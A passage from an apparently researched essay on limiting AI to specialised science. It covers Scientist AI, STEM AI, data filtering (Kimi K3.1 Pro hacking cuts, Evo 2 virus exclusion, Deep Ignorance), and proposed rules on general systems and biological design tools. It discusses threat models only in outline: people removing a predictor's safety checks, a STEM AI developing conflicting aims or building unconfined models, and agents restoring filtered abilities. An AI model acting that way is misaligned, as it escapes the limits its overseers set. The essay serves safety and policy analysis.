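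The simplest version of the loop would be poor at strategy, because 10 options at each step make 10 billion possible 10-step plans, far too many to rate one by one. But the user could ask what a skilled strategist would do next, and the 2025 paper warns that people might do this. Bengio and colleagues also expect a good Predictor to retain the information that a language model uses to predict text. The Predictor could therefore help suggest plans as well as rate them.

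Mistakes might limit how well the loop works for a while. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and no mistake can be repaired, a 100-step project succeeds only about 37% of the time. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that systems trained on records of other people's actions are often poor at predicting the effects of their own. This is a reason to doubt that a mediocre predictor would make a good agent, but the objection assumes a very good predictor.

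The objection therefore refutes any claim that Scientist AI would make powerful agents hard to build. By itself, the Predictor would lack general strategic competence because it couldn't reach any goals, but it would contain most of the knowledge a strategist needs. Anyone with full access to it could add the loop and remove the safety checks.

The objection is less damaging to Bengio's main claim, that the Predictor would have no hidden goals of its own. In the loop, the user writes the goal where others can read it, and the program can record each action and ask permission before taking it. Deleting the program leaves only the Predictor, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning may keep its own goals after the scaffold around it is deleted. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who could build a safe agent could probably build a dangerous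 one by the same methods, so this problem isn't limited to designs like Bengio's.

If someone put AlphaFold in the same loop, the resulting agent could predict little except the shapes of proteins. Leaving out knowledge limits what people can do with a system even when they supply the goals. Scientist AI does not have this limit, because it is designed to protect against goals that nobody chose.

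## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Scientist AI would know about people, money and power but have no goals. A developer could instead build AI in the usual way but leave some subjects out of its training. Such a system might still pursue goals, but it would know too little about the world to pursue the dangerous ones well.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes an ambitious version of this idea called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect the network's internals to make sure that its reasoning stays within those fields.

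The main purpose of restricting the training data is to keep the model from learning how people think. A system that can't model people would be much worse at tricking them. Hubinger, then at MIRI, also thinks such a system would be less likely to become an agent, because a model that learns to predict agents may start to behave like one. The restriction might sacrifice little economic value, since solving purely scientific problems such as protein folding could bring larger benefits than any other use of advanced AI.

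But Hubinger doubts the restriction would be enough. A STEM AI trained to perfection would probably still develop aims that conflict with ours. It could also create other models that do think about the outside world. For instance, it might write a learning program to analyse measurements, and nothing would confine that program to science. Hubinger therefore wants developers to check that the model does no internal search for the best outcome, or that any such search is short-sighted.

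A STEM AI would also be useless for making other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might speed up development of the technology needed to build dangerous AI without helping anyone control that AI.

In 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers surveyed the AI models then used in science. One had suspected that learning to do science would make a model especially likely to become an agent, but dropped the idea after failing to explain why an experiment would need more persistence than cooking from a recipe. Another came to think that the skills for autonomous research are close to general problem-solving, and so are more likely to emerge in a powerful general model than in a narrow scientific one.

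The first change of mind mildly favors STEM AI, and the second counts against it. If research ability is mostly general problem-solving, leaving out history and politics removes much of what a system could plan about, but not its ability to plan. These were impressions from a short project with models like GPT-4, so they are weaker evidence than tests in which developers removed data.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

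Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made a much smaller cut in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as the older Kimi K3 with far more *post-training*, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

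Moonshot planned to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers it had learned, which would let anyone download, run and modify the model. A company can't recall published weights, so it has a strong reason to remove dangerous abilities beforehand.

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes this an unusually informative case. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

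| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so about 83% of the improvement remained. But removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model remained strong at ordinary coding, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test.

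This is close to Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars, with coding as the red cars and security as the blue ones. Moonshot stopped teaching the model about security, but it learned security skills anyway. However, the company didn't repeat the main stage of training, so the new model kept whatever Kimi K3 already knew about security. The filter may also have missed some material. A model that had never read about security might have gained much less from coding practice.

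These figures don't show how easily further training would restore the missing 9.5 points, but few attackers would need to restore them. The released model already solves four in five tasks, and Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek solves 85.7%.

### Viruses and Evo 2

Evo 2 is a specialised system that learned from DNA instead of text. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from every domain of life. It learned to predict the next letter, which lets it estimate the effects of mutations or write new sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants, so that people couldn't easily use it to design dangerous viruses.

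The exclusion worked well in the released model. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when researchers asked for such viruses, the model produced only random DNA. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says the exclusion also made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. This is a drawback because scientists who develop vaccines could use those predictions too.

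Evo 2 retained information about *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect only bacteria. In an experiment described by ScienceBlog, 16 newly designed bacteriophages, about 5.6% of the designs, could replicate and suppress their target bacteria without harming unrelated strains. The model could evidently still do useful work with bacteriophages after another group of viruses was left out of its training data.

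It is harder to judge how long such a gap would last if someone trained the model further. Evo 2 already models genes, proteins and bacteriophages well, so it might need fewer examples of the missing viruses than a new model would. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out two ways to check. One is to train Evo 2 on some data of the missing kind and see how far the improvement spreads. The other is to look inside the network for relevant information that doesn't show up in its output.

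*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses another good measure, the amount of computing a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one of the same size. The study also repeats its measurements without retroviruses. These viruses copy their genes into their hosts' DNA, so traces can remain in data about animals even after a developer removes every virus.

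### Biology and medicine in language models

A genome is fairly easy to filter out because it usually comes with the name of its species. A dangerous fact is harder to find because it could be in any of a language model's hundreds of millions of training documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a filter could still find enough of these facts.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological hazards. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler filter used a small AI model to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

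O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can often guess. In the original version of the test, for example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

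The gap was also fairly durable. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training had withstood less than a tenth as much such text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to quickly undo one of those safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

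However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could do more. They think obtaining good data would be harder. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used.

Filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so the filter gave much less protection in that setting. A model that can search the web could therefore fill many of the gaps in its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine in such cases, so the model might not add much.

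Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. For example, the filter might remove a remark about food poisoning from an article about growing vegetables indoors and keep the rest.

The finer filter worked much better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with the finer filter scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and about the same in other subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring knowledge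 that a leading method had removed after training.

Filtering became more effective as the models got larger, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. As a compromise, they suggest that a company release the filtered model to the public and train the missing subject back into a version for trusted users.

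### Missing facts and missing skills

The two text-filtering studies mostly removed facts, and those facts largely stayed missing. Moonshot tried to remove a skill and mostly failed. One explanation is that a model can rebuild a missing skill from its other abilities but can't rebuild a missing fact that way.

Someone who knows how to multiply and subtract could work out long division without a teacher, but they couldn't work out a stranger's phone number, however intelligent they were. A random ten-digit number contains log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits of information, none of which follow from arithmetic. Scientific facts are less random than phone numbers, so a good model can guess some of them, but many still have to come from a measurement or a document.

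O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction to account for the mixed results of earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking is a skill, not a tendency, so this supports the explanation only indirectly.

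Other differences between the cases could explain the results. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, while the other researchers filtered from the start. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. And Moonshot tested its model's capabilities, while O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge.

A fair test would hold these things constant. Researchers could train two models of the same size from scratch, one without the properties of a few thousand drugs and the other without any practice at finding bugs in programs. They could then retrain each model on what it had missed and calculate

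recovery cost = tokens needed to match an unfiltered model / tokens in the original training.

If the explanation is right, the model trained without debugging practice should need much less training to recover the skill. It might even recover part of it from ordinary programming, without seeing any bug reports.

Even if gaps in a model's factual knowledge last longer than gaps in its skills, they are easier to fill from outside. A search engine can supply a phone number in a second, but not ten years' experience of negotiation. Still, written help can improve a skill. The group that surveyed scientific models in 2023 had GPT-4 work out which objects would switch on a machine. It got every object right in 3 of 25 attempts when it designed its own format for taking notes, and in 11 of 25 when the researchers gave it the best format from earlier attempts.

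### Could a developer leave out strategy?

General strategic competence is mostly a set of skills, so it is probably closer to hacking than to medical facts. It is also much harder to find in the training data because, unlike medicine, it has no distinctive vocabulary. For example, two friends planning a surprise party have to coordinate, keep a secret and predict what a third person will notice, but they may not use any words that a filter would catch.

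Models can also learn from small amounts of material scattered through their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases on English web pages. Scientific papers similarly contain a little strategy, because scientists use them to answer critics, compete for priority and explain why they abandoned a plan. A model trained only on papers would therefore still learn a little about rivals.

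Some parts of strategic competence would be easier to leave out than others:

| Skill | What else teaches it | Scientific work that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how an opponent will respond | Military history, commentary on games | Designing secure codes, studying how parasites evolve |
| Working out what another person believes | Novels, ordinary conversation | Psychology, explaining a proof |
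| Spending a limited budget over several months | Business records | Running a laboratory |
| Changing a plan that isn't working | Almost any story | Nearly all research |

A developer could remove most novels and military history without making a model much worse at chemistry. But research itself teaches the last two skills, so a filter that removed them would also remove much of what makes a good scientist. Rathi and Radford's medical filter slightly weakened biology, the field closest to medicine, and stricter filters made their models worse at everything. A strategy filter would probably weaken more fields, because strategy is closely related to many more of them than medicine is.

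Whether the remaining model could do frontier science depends on the field. Pure mathematics is the most promising, since the ideas behind the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from within mathematics. However, nobody has shown that a model trained only on mathematics could find them. Chemistry and molecular biology also seem possible if people choose the goals and run the laboratory. Medicine would be much harder, because patients forget their pills, drop out of trials and report their symptoms in ordinary language.

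The model would also struggle to understand its users. A chemist might ask for "something cheaper that the students can't hurt themselves with", which makes sense only to someone who knows about prices and students. A general-purpose model could translate such requests into technical specifications, much as Gemini translated problems for AlphaProof. But the complete system would then include all the knowledge the developer had left out.

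Finally, a system could learn about people after its release. GPT-6 Astra can already learn the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. A STEM AI with similar abilities could learn a lot about the staff of a laboratory from a year of messages with them, so its developer would also have to limit what it sees and remembers. AlphaFold avoids this problem because it starts afresh with every protein. A system that runs a research programme can't start afresh each time, because it has to remember which experiments failed and why.

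## Rules that would allow specialised science and stop general systems

A company that leaves agency or dangerous knowledge out of its AI may lose customers to companies that don't. A law could remove this disadvantage by setting the same limits for everyone. Several proposals would restrict general systems while allowing, or even encouraging, specialised ones. They all rely on scientific capability being separable from general strategic competence, because the more science specialised systems can do, the less would be lost by restricting general ones.

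### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car has the first, GPT-4 has the second and AlphaFold has the third. The rules would tighten with each property:

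| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is low enough) |
| Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
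| All three, and above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the training cap is about 50 times as high.

Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even if they weren't negligent. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable. Narrow means "having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations". A passive system must stay passive "even under modest modification", so a language model that a short program could turn into an agent wouldn't qualify.

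### The draft agreement from MIRI

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits training by its size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", developers need no permission.
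- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors must approve the training in advance, with access to the code and data.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", training is banned.

The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ FLOP. The Strict Threshold is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and some 2025 models had already exceeded it.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The draft assumes that each chip manages about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in practice, so reaching the Strict Threshold on 16 of them would take

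10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years.

The draft has two provisions for specialised systems. Under the first, research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or materials science, is "permitted and encouraged" if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The second allows exemptions from the training limits for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and anything else "deemed safe by the Director-General", who runs the coalition's technical body. An exempt system can exceed even the Strict Threshold, but the United States or China can veto the exemption. A specialised system therefore needs permission only if it is large.

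### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports lifting the ban. It contains no numbers or exemptions. The statement launched on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

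The organisers have described superintelligence in two ways. The text above the statement refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Their press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at science, programming and writing but couldn't run a company might meet the second definition but not the first. The press release calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in areas such as health and energy, so the campaign doesn't aim to stop systems like AlphaFold.

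### Four systems under each rule

The European Union's AI Act already requires regulators to decide which models are general, although it mostly imposes duties such as documentation on their developers and doesn't ban the models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that doesn't meet them is covered if it turns out to be general.

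| System | Aguirre's tiers | MIRI draft | Superintelligence statement | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Strong in one property | Free to train | Allowed | Not general-purpose |
| AlphaProof | Strong in one, two or three, depending on the reading | Close to the ban, so it may need an exemption | Allowed | Probably not general-purpose |
| A leading 2026 model used only for mathematics | Strong in all three | Legal to run if it already exists, but illegal to train a new one | Depends on the definition | General-purpose |
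| A laboratory agent built on that model | Strong in all three | The same | Depends on the definition | Contains a general-purpose model |

AlphaFold is easy to classify because its training compute is far below the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold. Aguirre estimates that it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the threshold.

AlphaProof is much harder to classify. It is probably "intelligent" in Aguirre's sense, and it works through long proofs without help, which might count as autonomy. The Commission would exclude a model that only plays games, but Aguirre classes MuZero, a Google program that learns board games and video games, as strongly general. If learning many games makes a system general, learning many fields of mathematics might too.

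The MIRI draft counts practice by trial and error as training. AlphaProof's main phase used 4,000 chips for the equivalent of 20 days. If each chip averaged 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is only a guess, the total would be

4,000 × 20 × 86,400 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is just under the Strict Threshold, and AlphaProof would have exceeded it if its chips had run twice as fast. Aguirre's total would be higher because it includes the compute used to train any larger model that supplied data. AlphaProof's total would include the compute used to train Gemini, which wrote or translated most of its practice problems. The same would apply to Bengio and colleagues' idea of using a generalist to write training data for a narrow system.

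Most of these rules treat a general-purpose model as general even if it is used only for mathematics. The EU definition covers a model that can do many tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Aguirre similarly judges a system by what people could easily make it do.

The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, because its authors judged in 2025 that those models couldn't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a dangerous model, rules must also cover how people run it. Models in late 2026 are much more capable, so letting people run existing models now looks riskier.

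Laboratory agents show why it matters whether a rule covers the model or the whole system. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, yet Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions. Aguirre's written definition fits this case better than his GPT-4 example does, because it includes any system that people can easily adapt to many-step tasks. The MIRI draft's thresholds apply only to training, so putting an existing model into a scaffold wouldn't cross any of them.

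### Computing power, generality or use

A limit on computing power is the easiest kind to enforce, because developers can estimate how much they will use before they start training, and inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

The drawback is that the amount of computing used to train a system is a poor guide to what it has learned. Evo 2, the DNA model, almost certainly exceeded the Strict Threshold, although it models only genomes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that Evo 2's developers used 2,000 H100s and that the final training run would have cost about $10 million. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, those chips would reach the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, and $10 million would pay for far longer than that.

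A fixed limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. They therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well. But many methods that improve a specialised prover, such as better reinforcement learning, might also improve a general-purpose model, so this restriction could affect specialised science too.

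Tests of generality would treat Evo 2 more sensibly, but they require judgement about how many tasks make a system general. They also work best after training, when a dangerous model might already exist. Checking the training data beforehand would help, because it is much easier to confirm that a dataset contains only DNA sequences than to confirm that a finished model contains no strategic knowledge. This check would work less well for a system trained on scientific papers, which contain scattered material about people and plans.

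The third option is to limit use. A company could offer a general-purpose model through a service that accepts only formal statements and returns only proofs. Mathematicians would keep nearly all of the benefit, and people couldn't use the service to plan a takeover of a rival firm. However, the model would still have its other abilities, and people could use them if someone stole the weights or the company removed the restriction.

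None of the three rules directly measures general strategic competence. Aguirre's tiers come closest, since a system that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent would probably have it. But a developer could fall into the top tier with a broad laboratory system that is very bad at dealing with rivals.

### Funding natural law models

A government could also make specialised systems more attractive by funding them. IFP proposes that science funders support more *natural law models*, which learn about a natural phenomenon from experiments or physical simulations. Its examples include AlphaFold, Evo 2, GNoME and the weather model GenCast. IFP accepts that, despite their name, these models may learn only useful approximations.

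Specialised scientific models need experts who understand both AI and the science, and enough computing power, though the amount varies enormously. Training GenCast probably cost about $10,000, and training Evo 2 about a thousand times as much. But IFP considers data the main obstacle. AlphaFold was trained on an archive of protein structures that dates from 1971, and few fields have anything comparable.

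Different models need different types of data. A model like AlphaFold needs matched pairs, such as sequences and the structures they fold into. A model like Evo 2 can learn from DNA sequences alone, because it looks for patterns within one type of data. Data quality also matters. GenCast's data came from fitting a physical model to real weather observations. This fitting can produce records that break the laws of physics, and a network may learn these errors.

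IFP recommends a different response for each kind of shortage:

- If the data exist but are scattered, funders should pay for common formats and shared archives.
- If known experiments could produce the data, automated laboratories could run them.
- If no instrument can make the measurements, funders should first develop one. Biologists, for example, still struggle to track many different molecules inside a cell over time.

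Funders could then offer prizes for the best model, much as CASP's ranking of entrants served as an informal prize for protein structure prediction. IFP warns that existing models mostly came from the easy opportunities, so the next ones will need more effort.

Some people expect general-purpose models to overtake all of these specialised models. They cite the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, that general methods tend to beat specialised ones as computing power grows. IFP replies that specialised models are already useful and could save lives before that question is settled. It adds that the data would be valuable either way, because developers could also use the data to train general-purpose models.

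This is a good argument for collecting data, but it doesn't show that specialised models will keep up. If general-purpose models outperform them, the new datasets will make the general models better at science too. IFP also expects AI agents to use natural law models and doesn't propose to restrict those agents. Under its plan, science would therefore lose less from a ban on general systems, but the plan wouldn't make a ban more likely.

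### The cost of slower science

If general-purpose models are better at science than specialised ones, banning more capable general-purpose models means giving up discoveries. General-purpose models have already made such discoveries in mathematics. Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and an OpenAI model solved or made progress on hundreds of other problems. No specialised prover has matched these results, perhaps because general-purpose models are trained on such a wide range of text.

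Aguirre calls slower medical progress "a real cost" but thinks society would lose surprisingly little, because millions of human scientists could use better tools. He adds that people can always build general systems later, when they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still get the benefits. He doesn't account for people who would die of a curable disease during the wait.

Whether a ban does more good than harm depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a ban causes a ten-year delay in treatments that would save 5 million lives a year. The delay would lead to 50 million deaths. If the ban also lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it saves an expected 40 million, fewer than die because of the delay. Counting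 future generations would make the case for the ban much stronger.

Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, doubts that autonomous systems would bring such large benefits. They produce a lot of poor work that people must sort through, and Hosseini would prefer AI that checks research done by people. This concern is reasonable in fields where checking is slow, but much weaker in mathematics.

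### Specialised parts and determined rivals

A law that allows specialised systems might still fail to prevent a general one, because an agent could use the specialised systems as tools. Claude has already used protein-design models this way. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents and found that they could begin to select and operate specialised biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents might also recreate restricted tools from published research or restore abilities that a developer had filtered out.

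Aguirre welcomes combined systems if people can understand and control how the parts work together. His cap on running speed would count all the networks that contribute to an answer, so a developer couldn't avoid it by dividing a system into pieces. The MIRI draft has no equivalent cap on running systems, but it would limit the planner that chooses the tools. A protein model helps an agent produce better proteins without improving its judgement about rivals, so an agent with a weak planner would remain weak at strategy.

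Companies and states also have strong reasons to break the rules. Gwern Branwen's argument that agents will outcompete tools matters less if the law binds every company, but it still applies between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between just the US and China might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want global enforcement, including inspections, chip controls and sanctions, but acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

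Exemptions for specialised science create another opportunity to cheat. A government could describe a large training run as medical research and add general text to the data. Inspectors with access to the data would probably notice, but they couldn't inspect a facility they hadn't found. The more valuable general systems become, the more a government gains by building one in secret.

### Biological design tools

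People can misuse a specialised system even if it can't escape human control. Biological design tools help scientists develop vaccines and medicines, but someone could also use them to make a pathogen more harmful. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 advanced tools. They rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as needing individual review, together almost half of the tools.

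The rules for general systems would not cover many of these tools. A model that only designs proteins isn't general-purpose under the EU guidelines, and the MIRI draft encourages research on drug discovery. Aguirre suggests that an expert AI for virology should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. That exception is necessary, but it means regulators must assess what each specialised system can do as well as how general it is.

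Limits on use are more suitable here. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* recommends building technical safeguards into the tools and managed access, in which developers control who can use the software. IFP similarly suggests checking users' identities and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Developers can also leave hazardous data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did.

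Rules could also control access to biological data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that companies already keep much of their biological data private, so open data and tools from universities are a greater concern. Guerra, who worked on the RAND roadmap, proposes large new data collections for curing diseases, and would give only legitimate scientists access to the parts that are easiest to misuse. Someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and strict criteria could exclude small laboratories with no record of misuse if they lack a powerful institution to vouch for them.
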